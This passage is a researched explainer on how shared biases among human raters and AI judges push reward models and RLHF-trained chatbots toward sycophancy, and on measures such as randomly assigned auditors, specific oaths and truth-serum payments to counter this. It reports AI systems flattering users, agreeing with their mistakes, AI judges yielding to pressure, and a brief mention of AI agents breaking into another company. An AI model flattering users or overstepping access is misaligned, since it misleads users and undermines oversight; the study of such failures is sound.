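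The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate a break-in by its AI agents at another company. He said that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI gave him no further details. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. They also feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

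The public accounts don't settle who is right. OpenAI may have had good grounds that it can't disclose, and the researchers may have acted properly. But employees who believe that speaking frankly to an assessor could get them fired have a reason to keep quiet about a fault. If motivated blindness applies to them, they also have a reason not to notice the fault, and an assessor who asked them about it would get a sincere but wrong answer.

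## How a shared error passes from labels into a model

A label that favours the wrong answer does lasting harm only if training preserves the error. Averaging many labels removes most random errors but not shared ones, and later training can make a shared error larger.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether muscle can turn into fat and adds that they think it can. In one answer the chatbot agrees, and in the other it correctly says that muscle can't turn into fat.

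### What a shared pull does to the labels

Engineers usually connect labels to scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If *d* is the correction's score minus the agreeing answer's score, the chance that a rater prefers the correction is

P = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

The logistic function gives the correction a 50% chance of being preferred when the two answers score the same, 73% when the correction leads by 1 and 95% when it leads by 3. Training a reward model applies the formula in reverse, so if 73% of labels favour the correction, the model learns a lead of 1.

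Suppose the correction is better by 1, meaning that raters with nothing at stake would choose it 73% of the time. If misreadings and wrong clicks flip 20% of labels at random, 64% of labels still favour the correction (0.8 × 73% + 0.2 × 27%). If every rater instead feels the same pull, *b*, towards agreeable answers, the formula uses *d* − *b* in place of *d*. A pull of 1.5 turns the correction's lead of 1 into a deficit of 0.5, and only 38% of labels favour it.

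| | No errors | 20% of labels flip at random | Shared pull of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels favouring the correction | 73% | 64% | 38% |
| Chance that a majority of 5 raters favours it | 88% | 75% | 28% |
| Chance that a majority of 25 raters favours it | 99% | 92% | 10% |
| Correction's lead in the learned score | 1 | 0.57 | −0.5 |

The numbers are invented, but the effect of panel size follows from a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If voters make independent errors, a larger group is more reliable when each voter is right more than half the time and less reliable when each is right less than half the time.

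The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns against treating votes as independent just because the voters don't influence one another. Shared evidence, a shared language or even a hot room can push them all the same way. Raters who work alone may still share guidelines, pay rules and a wish to be kind. If a shared influence makes raters wrong more often than right on 10% of questions, even an enormous panel will get those questions wrong.

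Developers often collect only one label per pair, so there may be no panel. The reward model then does the averaging by learning which features the preferred answers share. More labels make its estimate more precise, which in this example means closer to −0.5. Random flips shrink the correction's lead but can't reverse it unless they affect more than half the labels.

A pull of 1.5 is strong, since it multiplies the odds of choosing the agreeable answer by about 4.5. A pull of 0.5 would leave the correction with 62% of labels, and on this one pair that result would look much like random error. The effect is greatest when the answers are close in quality. A pull of 1.5 cuts the correction's share from 50% to 18% when the answers are equally good, but only from 98% to 92% when the correction leads by 4.

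The arithmetic is the same whether the raters' bias comes from motivated blindness, kindness or a misconception they share with the user. Users rate flattering advice higher, which is direct evidence that some bias exists, but its size among paid raters is unknown.

### How training enlarges the error

When engineers train the AI system against the reward model, they penalise it for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, this training multiplies the old probability of each answer by eᵝʳ and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%. *r* is the reward model's score for the answer, and β is the optimisation strength, which is higher when the penalty is weaker.

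Suppose the system wrongly agrees with users 20% of the time before this training, and the shared pull makes agreeing answers score 0.5 higher than corrections. At strength 1, training multiplies the odds of wrongly agreeing, originally 1 to 4, by e⁰·⁵, or 1.65, so the system wrongly agrees 29% of the time. At strength 4, the factor is e², or 7.4, and the rate rises to 65%. With the randomly flipped labels, the same training would have reduced the rate to 12% at strength 1 and 2.5% at strength 4.

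Even a small effect can grow in this way. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's example where strain shifts an even split to 53 against 47, the comforting answer's score rises by about 0.12. A system that would otherwise give that answer half the time would give it 53% of the time at strength 1 and 62% at strength 4.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this result:

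new rate − old rate = Cov(*g*, eᵝʳ) / *Z*

For sycophancy, *g* is 1 if a response agrees with the user's mistake and 0 if it doesn't, and *Z* is the average of eᵝʳ. Wrong agreement rises exactly when the covariance, Cov, is positive. This means that agreeing responses have larger values of eᵝʳ on average than the others, and so tend to be over-represented among responses with high scores.

The covariance is taken over the responses the system would have given before this training, so the result also depends on how often the system already wrongly agreed. If it never did, there is nothing for the reward to amplify. With a starting rate of 1% and the same score gap of 0.5, the rate rises to 1.6% at strength 1 and 7% at strength 4.

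When optimisation is weak, the theorem reduces to what Shapira and colleagues call the mean-gap condition: wrong agreement rises if agreeing responses have a higher average score than correcting ones. A developer can check this by scoring a sample of each. When optimisation is stronger, the averages can predict the wrong direction, because a few very high scores dominate the result. Suppose every agreeing response scores 1, while 90% of corrections score 0 and the other 10% score 2. The agreeing responses have the higher average, and at strength 1 wrong agreement rises from 20% to 29%. At strength 4 it falls to about 4%, because the system mostly gives the few high-scoring corrections. A few very high-scoring flattering answers could instead increase wrong agreement.

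### From raters' bias to the score gap

Shapira and colleagues connect the score gap to raters by considering pairs of responses, one agreeing and one correcting. For each pair, they take the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the agreeing response, then average across pairs. If the labels fit the Bradley-Terry model and there are enough of them, agreeing responses get the higher average score exactly when this average log-odds is positive. In the muscle example, the average log-odds is 0.5.

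The logarithm gives one-sided comparisons a lot of weight. Suppose nine-tenths of the agreeing responses each beat a correction 60% of the time, while the remaining tenth are absurd and win only 1% of the time. The agreeing responses win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average score is slightly lower than the correction's. How often raters choose agreeable answers is therefore an imperfect guide to what a reward model will learn. Real preferences may also not fit the formula, and then the result is guaranteed only if the raters' bias is large compared with the reward model's errors.

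The bias favours whatever the user believes, so balancing a dataset between political sides would not remove it. A reward model could learn to favour agreement both with users who think a tax is too high and with users who think it is too low.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might have this bias: they may want to support the user, or they may hold the same mistaken belief. The second should matter most when the person who asked the question also rates the answers, so they conjecture, but did not test, that users' ratings produce more sycophantic models than strangers' ratings do. Motivated blindness leads to the same prediction for questions about users' own conduct, but the cause would be users' self-image, so simply comparing users with strangers would not show which explanation is right.

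### Do real reward models favour agreement?

Shapira and colleagues tested three public reward models trained on human comparisons. They took quiz questions with known answers and added either a user's hesitant wrong guess or a challenge to the chatbot's first reply, such as "Are you sure?" For each question, they generated 64 responses with the chatbot instructed to support the user and 64 with it instructed to be accurate. The reward models gave responses that agreed with the user a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of questions.

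That is a substantial minority, but the reward models still favoured correction on most questions. Style may explain some of the preference for supportive answers, because a chatbot told to support the user may also sound warmer or more confident, and the researchers did not control for tone or length. A few questions were also poor tests of honesty, such as one in which the user guessed that the chatbot's favourite colour was blue.

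The researchers then had a different language model write several responses to each question and used a reward model to pick the highest-scoring one. This method, called best-of-N, applies more optimisation as the number of responses grows. Picking from more responses made the chosen one more sycophantic on questions where the reward model had favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. The language model also became more sycophantic after full training with human feedback.

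These results support the theorem about optimisation better than they support the link to raters. The researchers used the same reward model to measure the tilt and to pick the responses, so the picked responses were likely to show the same tilt. They also did not vary the labels to see whether the tilt changed.

A reward model can get preferences from its raters, but also from the language model it is built on, which has already learned from large amounts of text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. When scoring one-word answers to the question of what is the greatest thing ever, the models built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about freedom and success, and those built on Gemma to words about love and friendship. The difference appeared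 even when the preference data were identical. So if a reward model favours agreement, the people who labelled its data are not necessarily the cause.

Reward models also exaggerate some tilts in their data more than others. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote responses to add one feature at a time, then compared the preferences of four reward models with the majority view of three people. In a sample of the training data, when only one of two responses used jargon, that response won 54.4% of the time. This tilt is slight, but the reward models disagreed with people about jargon on more than half of the rewritten pairs. They chose the flattering version about as often as people did. So a tilt towards flattery need not grow when the reward model learns it, though later optimisation could still enlarge it.

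### A penalty for agreeing

Shapira and colleagues propose removing the effect by subtracting a penalty, λ, from the score of any response that agrees with a user's mistake:

λ = (1/β) × log(*m*₁/*m*₀)

Here *m*₁ is the average of eᵝʳ among agreeing responses and *m*₀ is the same average among correcting ones. If *m*₁ is no larger than *m*₀, the penalty is zero. In the muscle example, the penalty is 0.5 at any strength, which cancels the score gap and holds wrong agreement at 20%. Shapira and colleagues prove that this penalty changes the trained system the least of all the ways to stop wrong agreement from rising. A separate penalty for every question would be impractical, so they suggest a single penalty that works on average.

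The system would still wrongly agree as often as it did before the training. The developer also has to know when the user is wrong and needs a program that recognises agreement. That is feasible for a question about muscle and fat. It is much harder in the care-home example, because people disagree about what the woman owes her father and a reply can take her side just by leaving him out. If the program makes mistakes, training will also tend to reward responses that exploit them.

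Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty, but there is earlier evidence for the general approach. Papadatos and Freedman (*Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, 2024) looked for markers of sycophancy inside a reward model and penalised responses that showed them. This made several open models less sycophantic. It is still unknown whether the smaller correction that Shapira and colleagues derived would preserve more of the benefits of human feedback.

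### Would raters or AI judges notice?

Wu's experiment with secretly swapped choices suggests that asking raters to explain their decisions would not be a good way to help them catch their own mistakes. Fifty people recruited through Prolific each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After ten of these choices, they had to explain their decision on a page that showed only the response they had supposedly picked. In four of the ten cases, the page showed the response they had rejected. Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

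One participant had chosen an answer about why people call Lucifer the morning star. The page then showed the other answer in its place, which said that Lucifer was a planet, and the participant praised it for being "specific and accurate". People clearly defended the substituted response in 42 of the 200 cases, while in 69 their explanation still fitted the response they had chosen. Another 71 explanations were too vague to classify, such as "Good response. I like it".

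A real platform would record the original choice and not change it, so the 91% of swaps that people missed is not an error rate for labels. Many platforms also keep both responses on the screen, which should make a mix-up easier to spot. But if people can justify a choice they never made, a sensible explanation for a label is weak evidence that the label is sound.

Wu also tested 15 AI models as judges, since developers increasingly use them in place of raters. After each model chose a response and gave its reasons, the experimenter calmly referred to the other response as the model's choice. Nine models accepted this false claim no more than 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. Some of the models that rarely accepted the claim seem to have relied on their written reasons. When the first answer contained only the choice, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance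 rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, and three other models became significantly more likely to accept the claim.

Most of the models changed their choice under open pressure. When the experimenter said the other response was much better and asked them to reconsider, the median model switched 91.4% of the time. This figure covers 13 models, because a coding error invalidated the test for two others. Nobody normally argues with an AI judge during labelling, so the result is mainly a reason not to show judges anyone else's opinion. Newer models may switch less often than these, which are no longer current.

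AI judges can favour flattery without any pressure. In tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, three AI judges preferred the flattering response about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model that learned from the preferences of an AI judge following Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the reward model still learned to reward it. Replacing human raters with AI judges could therefore swap one shared error for another.

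### Why the usual test can miss the damage

In a third experiment, Wu took 160,800 comparisons that Anthropic had published and deliberately swapped the preferred and rejected responses in 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them. Wu then trained two reward models, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion, on each version.

Wu measured the reward signal as the average amount by which a reward model scored the preferred response above the rejected one in new, uncorrupted comparisons. This signal halved when 16.3% of labels were wrong for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one. Accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the preferred response scored higher, fell much less. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%.

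The Bradley-Terry formula explains most of this difference. Randomly flipping labels shrinks the gap between two scores but leaves the better response ahead, and accuracy depends only on which response is ahead. If every gap shrank by half, a developer could in principle compensate by doubling the optimisation strength, but the gaps did not shrink evenly. With 30% of labels flipped, the smaller model reversed about 20% of the preferences it had learned from clean data.

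The effect also depended on which labels were wrong. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. This is worrying if self-serving motives have most of their effect in near-ties. But Wu reversed every label in the chosen group. With a pull of 1.5, 18% of labels would still favour the correction even when the two answers were equally good.

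Wu then used the corrupted reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses and judged the choices with the model trained on clean labels. With half the labels swapped, the chosen responses were no better than random ones, as expected, because such labels contain no information about quality. Yet the corrupted model's own scores for its choices kept rising as it had more responses to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady improvement. The model tended to give longer responses higher scores.

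All of this corruption was artificial. Wu's main experiment swapped labels at random, so it shows how much random error a reward model can tolerate. The figures of 16.3% and 32.6% are therefore not safe limits for a shared error. In the muscle example, random flips reduce the correction's lead over the wrong answer, but a shared error puts the wrong answer ahead.

A shared error would also be harder to find by measuring accuracy. Wu tested the reward models on unaltered labels, but a developer's test labels usually come from the same kind of raters as the training labels. In the muscle example, a reward model that had learned to favour the agreeing answer would match 62% of new labels from those raters. A model that rightly favoured the correction would match only 38%, and the developer would probably discard it as less accurate.

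## Changing the work: pay, independence, instructions and accountability

If the test labels share the error in the training labels, a developer may never find it, so the error is worth trying to prevent. A vendor can change what raters stand to gain, or only ask them to be more honest or careful. Removing an incentive should work even if raters don't know that it affects their labels, whereas people with a blind spot won't notice the problem that an appeal to honesty relies on them to notice.

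### Auditors chosen by lottery

The best evidence for changing people's financial stake in their judgements comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories that could pollute heavily must submit a yearly audit. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial run with the state's pollution regulator. Under the existing system, each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The rules looked strict, since auditors needed relevant degrees, could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report.

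But plants that reported a payment paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) on average, according to a longer report on the trial, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013). A thorough audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the trial, cost about 40,000 rupees. At those prices, some auditors probably skipped some measurements.

The researchers randomly moved 233 of 473 plants to a new system with four changes. A lottery decided which auditor each plant got. A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to a random fifth of the sites and measured the pollution again. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate third of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the middle third 40,000 and the least accurate third 35,000.

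Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as below the legal limit. For soot and dust, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit when the true figure was 59%, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at the plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better people. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they expected the regulator to see the real readings. Gujarat adopted the reforms in January 2015.

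The trial tested all four changes together, so it can't show which of them mattered. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped independently of the other changes. All of this evidence is transferred from another setting, and much of it probably concerns deliberate cheating, since an auditor who reports a reading nobody took knows it is invented.

Sincere bias may be harder to remove. In the company-sale experiment by Moore and colleagues, agents leaned towards their clients even though they had been assigned at random and some earned a fixed fee. Those agents still had a client to advise, whereas the Gujarat auditors no longer really worked for the plant. If that difference matters, random assignment and a fixed fee will do little to reduce bias in raters who still see themselves as on the developer's side.

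### The same changes in a rating operation

With random assignment, nobody with an interest in a rating would choose who gives it. This would help most with safety ratings that a developer plans to publish and with comparisons against a competitor's model. Several developers could pay into a fund whose managers choose the vendor at random. The vendor would also have to stop dropping raters whose labels the client disliked, or the client would again influence who does the rating. The main drawback is that random assignment can send a medical conversation to someone who knows no medicine, so the pool would have to include only people qualified for the task.

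The flat fee in Gujarat was high enough to cover the work, but raters paid by the task lose money whenever they stop to check a doubtful claim. An hourly wage or a separate payment for each check removes that loss. Both cost more, and an hourly wage also rewards working slowly. A simpler fix is available to the vendor in the care-home example, which could pay for the written explanation, or require one whichever answer the rater chooses, so that the reassuring answer no longer saves any work.

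Rechecks are harder to copy. The engineers in Gujarat could measure the soot again, but no instrument can measure how kind a response is. Check items with answers from the guidelines are a poor substitute because they can teach raters to predict the checker's answer. A closer equivalent would be a second rater who has plenty of time, a fixed wage and no knowledge of the first label. If one such rater spends twice as long as usual on a fifth of the labels, labour costs rise by 40% at the same hourly pay. A panel of three would raise them by 120%. The second label is useful only if the second rater doesn't share the first rater's stake, and it can't reveal a misconception they both hold.

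Paying for accuracy is the riskiest part to transfer. If raters earn more by matching the recheckers, they have a reason to work out the recheckers' preferences and to adopt them, as Moore and colleagues warned about auditors. A vendor could reduce this danger by changing the recheckers often and keeping their preferences private, though raters would then learn less from their mistakes.

More checking may not help if it has few consequences. In a separate part of the Gujarat project, the researchers increased government inspections from about two a year to about four. Inspectors cited the plants for more violations, but in a preliminary analysis pollution did not fall significantly. The longer report suggests that the threat of punishment was still too remote.

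### Telling people about the conflict

Leaving the conflict of interest in place and disclosing it would be much cheaper. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) showed in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* how disclosure can backfire. They had 147 students play advisers or estimators in a game about the value of coins in a jar. Advisers examined each jar closely and suggested a value. Estimators read the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and then guessed its value. They earned more for more accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate, while others earned more when it was too high. For some of the advisers paid for high guesses, a note in large type under the advice told the estimator how the adviser was paid.

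Cain's dissertation contains the full results. Advisers also recorded a private estimate and were paid for its accuracy, so the researchers could see how far the advice differed from what each adviser believed.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice above the adviser's own estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

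Disclosure more than doubled the exaggeration. Estimators trusted the advice a little less, but not enough to offset the increase. Cain and his colleagues offer two explanations. Advisers may have felt that warning estimators gave them permission to exaggerate, a form of moral licensing, or they may have exaggerated to counter the suspicion they expected. Moral licensing has replicated poorly, so the second explanation deserves at least as much weight.

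The advisers' private estimates barely differed between the two conflict groups ($16.79 and $16.95), so most of the extra exaggeration was deliberate. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how disclosure affects people who know they are exaggerating than about bias people don't notice in themselves. Sah repeated it in 2019 and again found more biased advice after disclosure. FORRT's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records that Sah found little or no support for the effects on the people receiving the advice. In other experiments by Sah, disclosure made advice less biased, so its effect depends on the setting.

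The effect of disclosing a conflict of interest depends partly on whether the adviser can refuse the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014), advisers helped someone estimate how many dots in a grid were filled. When advisers had to accept a payment that rewarded overestimates, the advice of those who had to disclose it averaged 92 dots too high, compared with 29 for those who did not. In a second experiment, advisers could choose to be paid for accuracy instead. The conflicted payment was chosen by 33% of those who would have to disclose it and 63% of those who would not. Advice averaged 8 dots too high in the disclosure group and 62 in the other group.

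A rater paid by the task usually can't choose other terms. If the vendor tells the developer's engineers how it pays, the rater may assume the engineers will correct for any bias, and so take less care, though this prediction is untested. Disclosure looks more promising as a way to influence the companies, because they can choose how raters are paid. A developer that had to publish how its raters are paid might prefer to have them paid by the hour, much as the advisers in Sah and Loewenstein's research preferred to avoid conflicts of interest that they would have had to disclose.

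### Promises to be honest

The failed "signing at the top" study compared two places for a signature, so it didn't test whether a promise is better than no promise. *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2025) tested that with 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then reported their income and paid tax on that amount. Most of them first agreed to one of 21 oaths that a panel of 44 researchers had proposed and selected, while a comparison group saw no oath.

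Ten of the 21 oaths worked, raising the share of income that people declared by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The average gain across all 21 was 3.9 points, according to IESE Business School's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* (2025). The most effective oath named the exact act, honest reporting of income from the sorting task, and nearly halved evasion. Appeals to character did little, and "I am an honest person" was among the statements that failed, according to Young's *Do honesty oaths really make us behave honestly?* (2025). Two oaths, including the most effective one, worked better when people retyped them. Mazar and Ariely, whose earlier work on honesty has fared badly, were among the many researchers on the study, so a replication by an independent team would be useful.

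An earlier experiment used a workforce much closer to paid raters. Jacquemet, James and colleagues (2021), in *Do truth-telling oaths improve honesty in crowd-working?*, asked 1,366 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to flip a coin ten times for ten cents for each head they reported. They first asked half of the workers to swear on their honour to answer truthfully, and all but two agreed. The share who claimed ten heads was 17.8% without the oath and 12.9% with it. But about 42% of workers without the oath and 40% with it answered in under 30 seconds, too fast to have flipped a coin ten times. That difference could be chance, so the oath apparently did not get more people to do the task.

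"I will label honestly" is probably the wrong promise for raters, because a rater with a blind spot can make it sincerely and keep it without changing a single label. "I have looked up every reference in both answers" is better because it names something the rater either did or didn't do. Specific wording might also help with blind spots, since Young reports that the researchers think it makes a lie harder to justify to oneself, but this is an inference. Participants also swore only once, whereas a rater who retypes the same sentence two hundred times a week may stop reading it.

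### Paying for honesty when nobody knows the answer

Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, is a way to reward honest opinions without an answer key. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give each answer. Part of the payment rewards good predictions. The rest rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

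score = log(actual share / typical predicted share)

Suppose 40% of raters choose the critical answer to the woman whose father is in care, but the typical prediction was 25%. That answer scores log(0.40/0.25), or 0.47. The reassuring answer scores −0.22, because 60% choose it and the typical prediction was 75%. A rater can't know these figures beforehand. But people reasonably treat their own opinion as some evidence of what others think, so raters who hold an opinion should expect it to be more common than other raters would predict. In a large enough group with similar background beliefs, the best strategy is therefore to answer honestly, provided everyone else does too.

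That proviso is a weakness, because raters who talk to one another could agree on a profitable false answer. The payment also has to outweigh the stake. If each point were worth 50 cents, the critical answer would earn about 35 cents more than the reassuring one, but two minutes of unpaid writing would cost a rater who earns $30 an hour $1.

Even a perfect version of the scheme would pay raters only for giving their sincere opinion. It could deter a rater who sees that the critical answer is better but picks the other to save time. It would still pay a rater whose stake has already changed their opinion, because they would be reporting that opinion honestly. The predictions could still be useful to a developer, because if many raters choose the reassuring answer but predict that others will choose the critical one, something other than their opinion of the answers may be affecting their choices.

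### Why a lecture about bias is weak

Teaching raters that self-interest distorts judgement, as many employers would do first, may not make them guard against it in themselves. The people whom Babcock and Loewenstein taught about self-serving bias applied the lesson only to others, and raters could likewise accept it but think it describes their colleagues.

Raters who do apply it to themselves still have to work out how far their judgement is off, and in which direction. The buyers' agents in the company-sale experiment admitted to some bias, but correcting for all the bias they admitted would have closed only about 3% of the gap between their estimates and the experts'.

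Even telling people which way someone wants to push their answers may not help. In an experiment by Cain and Moore, 112 students answered factual questions, such as the population of the United States, with a chance of a $100 prize for accuracy. Each question came with a suggested figure that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some students read that the person making the suggestions wanted their answers to be too high, and others that the person wanted them too low. Answers shifted strongly towards the suggested figures, and the warnings had no significant effect. With about 14 students in each combination of suggestion and warning, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but it gives no reason to expect a large one.

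Ethical Systems' *Conflicts of Interest*, a guide to the research, recommends a technique called "consider the opposite". People ask themselves what they would like to be true, then look for reasons why it might be false. Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston reported in 1984 that this corrected bias better than telling people to be fair. It may work better because people can do it without having to detect their own bias. A rater who leans towards the reassuring answer would have to write down the best case for the critical one, which would be hard to do without mentioning the father.

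The evidence comes from other tasks, and the technique takes extra time. It could also make raters doubt a correct first reaction. They might, for example, invent merits for an answer that explains how to build a bomb. A vendor might therefore use the technique only when the two answers seem close, which is also when a rater's stake should have the most influence.

### Reasons, order and what raters can see

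Many rating forms ask for a reason after the choice, which is poor protection if raters are like the people who defended swapped answers in Wu's experiment. A form could instead ask raters to note what each answer leaves out and only then let them choose, so that they record the omissions before they have a choice to defend.

When raters learn about their stake may matter too. Seeing their commission before the evidence made some of Saccardo and Serra-Garcia's advisers more self-serving. By analogy, raters should note the faults in both answers before learning which choice will require extra work. This would be easy to arrange for an occasional task but almost impossible for a regular one, because raters soon learn the pay rules.

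A vendor can also hide which developer made each answer. A rater who doesn't know which answer is the client's can't favour it, knowingly or not, so the case for this measure doesn't depend on a psychological theory. It costs almost nothing, but raters may recognise some models by their style, and it doesn't help when both answers come from the same developer. It also doesn't address unpaid work.

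A little experimental evidence supports removing the timer, since whether an outcome was worded as a gain or a loss affected Kern and Chugh's participants only when they had to answer on instinct. However, extra time is expensive, and raters may not use it, as the Mechanical Turk workers who never flipped a coin had no deadline.

### Direct tests on raters

Very few researchers have tried such measures on people rating for AI training. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) tested a method they call reflexive annotating, in which 30 online workers thought about how their background shaped their judgements. Participants first described their ethnicity, gender and abilities and how these had affected their lives. They then rated the fairness of two short advertisements, one for a job and one for beauty products. Finally, they highlighted the passages that had mattered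 to them and explained which parts of their identity had influenced their reaction. The advertisements stood in for the outputs of a language model, so this is close to direct evidence.

Some people changed their minds. One woman had rated the job advertisement "very fair", then noticed that its requirement for native English speakers could exclude bilingual people who spoke the language perfectly. Others became more aware of what they might miss. One admitted that they had no first-hand understanding of disability and tended to overlook disabled people's needs.

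The exercise also had side effects. In follow-up interviews with five participants, one described painful childhood memories and another felt guilty about being privileged. Some workers seem to have disengaged, including one whose whole explanation was the word "Women". The task took an average of 32 minutes for two texts, or about £4.80 per person at £9 an hour. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that the method improves labels. It also asked people about who they are rather than what they stand to gain, so a rater could write thoughtfully about class and gender without considering the unpaid explanation.

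In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment on a different kind of shared error. They argue that a rater's preference depends on how capable the rater thinks the AI system is. A road along a cliff may be the best route for a car that drives perfectly but a terrible one for a car that sometimes swerves, so a rater who overestimates the car will teach it to take that road. In a simulated grid with dangerous squares, training generally went best when the simulated rater's belief about the system's ability was most accurate.

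Participants in the experiment compared 15 pairs of videos from a driving simulator. Each pair showed a faster drive and a more cautious one. Before they started, some watched the car drive well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and some watched neither. Those who had seen the crashes preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving (p = .015). The effect was small. If one person were picked at random from each of these two groups, the one who saw the crashes would have the more cautious average about 65% of the time, ignoring ties.

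Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no introductory video, so the experiment can't show whether either video improved on ordinary instructions. The analysis also covered only 46 people per group, out of 259 recruited, and only the answers they were extremely confident in. Even so, the experiment is direct evidence that a short briefing can move many raters in the same direction.

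A chatbot developer could show raters recent failures of the model they are about to judge. A rater who has just seen it invent three references may find a fourth less believable. Dandekar and colleagues suggest repeating such briefings as the model changes. But an outdated or exaggerated briefing would lead raters to make the same new error, and the people who write it may have their own reasons to present the model as safe or dangerous. Written guidelines carry the same risk. Wessel and colleagues' 2026 experiment with definitions of media bias showed that instructions can change labels, but not that they improve them.

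### Which measures to try first

The table puts the measures with the strongest evidence of benefit first. For all except the briefing and reflexive annotation, the evidence comes from other settings or the case rests on inference.

| Measure | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Independent assignment, full pay and rechecks together | Large field trial with auditors | High |
| An oath that names the exact act | Very large experiment, plus one with online workers; mainly affects cheating | Very low |
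| Disclosure where people can refuse the conflict | Several experiments with advisers | Low |
| A briefing on the model's real abilities | One small direct experiment; changes labels, benefit unproven | Low |
| Considering the opposite answer | Older experiments on other judgements | Moderate |
| More time | Small experiment on negotiation | Moderate to high |
| Reflexive annotation | Direct, but 30 people and no comparison group | High |
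| Hiding the developer's name | Untested on raters, but removes the information that favouritism needs | Very low |
| Noting faults before choosing | Inference from experiments on order and swapped choices | Low |
| Truth-serum payments | Mathematical argument; rewards sincerity only | Moderate |
| A lecture about bias | Related experiments found little or no benefit | Low |
| Disclosure where the conflict is unavoidable | Replicated evidence that it can make advice worse | Low |

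Cost affects which changes a vendor should make first. Hiding developers' names and requiring the same paperwork for both answers make sense even without a trial because they remove a reason to favour one answer and have few side effects. Full independence is worth paying for mainly in safety ratings and in comparisons that a developer will publish, because the client has most to gain from a particular verdict there. For everyday labels, the vendor could start by paying a random half of its raters for the time they spend checking, and have people on a fixed wage recheck a sample of both halves' labels.

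## Correcting labels after they are collected

Once a developer has half a million labels, it is too late to improve them by giving raters better pay and more independence. The developer can still discard some labels, give others less weight or adjust the training to allow for a bias. Each of these requires a way to find out which labels are wrong, and the usual checks don't provide one when raters make the same error.

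### Why the usual checks miss it

If most raters share the user's belief that muscle can turn into fat, they will agree with one another and repeat the mistake every time, so majority votes, agreement scores and consistency tests won't detect it. Check items help only if whoever wrote them knows the belief is false. If the writer works for the same organisation and shares the belief, the few raters who chose the correction will fail the check items, and the vendor may drop those raters.

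Asking more people to review a wrong label can increase confidence that it is right. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, model a vendor that keeps sending a label to reviewers, who approve or reject it. *w* is how well reviewers can tell right labels from wrong ones, and *d* is how strongly a shared bias pushes them to approve this label. The log-odds of approval are *w* for a right label that no bias affects, and *d* − *w* for a wrong label that the bias favours. If *d* is larger than *w*, reviewers approve the wrong label more often than they reject it. A vendor that treats each review as independent evidence then tends to become more certain that the label is right as reviews accumulate.

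If *d* is exactly twice *w*, reviewers approve both labels equally often, and no number of reviews can show which is right. Suppose *w* is 1, which gives an approval rate of 73%. The vendor is initially 70% sure that the label is right, and seven of ten reviewers approve it. If the vendor treats their verdicts as independent evidence, its confidence rises to 99%. If it allows for a 30% chance that the reviewers share the bias, its confidence levels off at about 84%, however many more reviewers it asks. Only evidence that the bias affects differently can raise its confidence further. The vendor also needs values for *w* and *d*, which it would have to guess for real raters.

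### Giving suspect labels less weight

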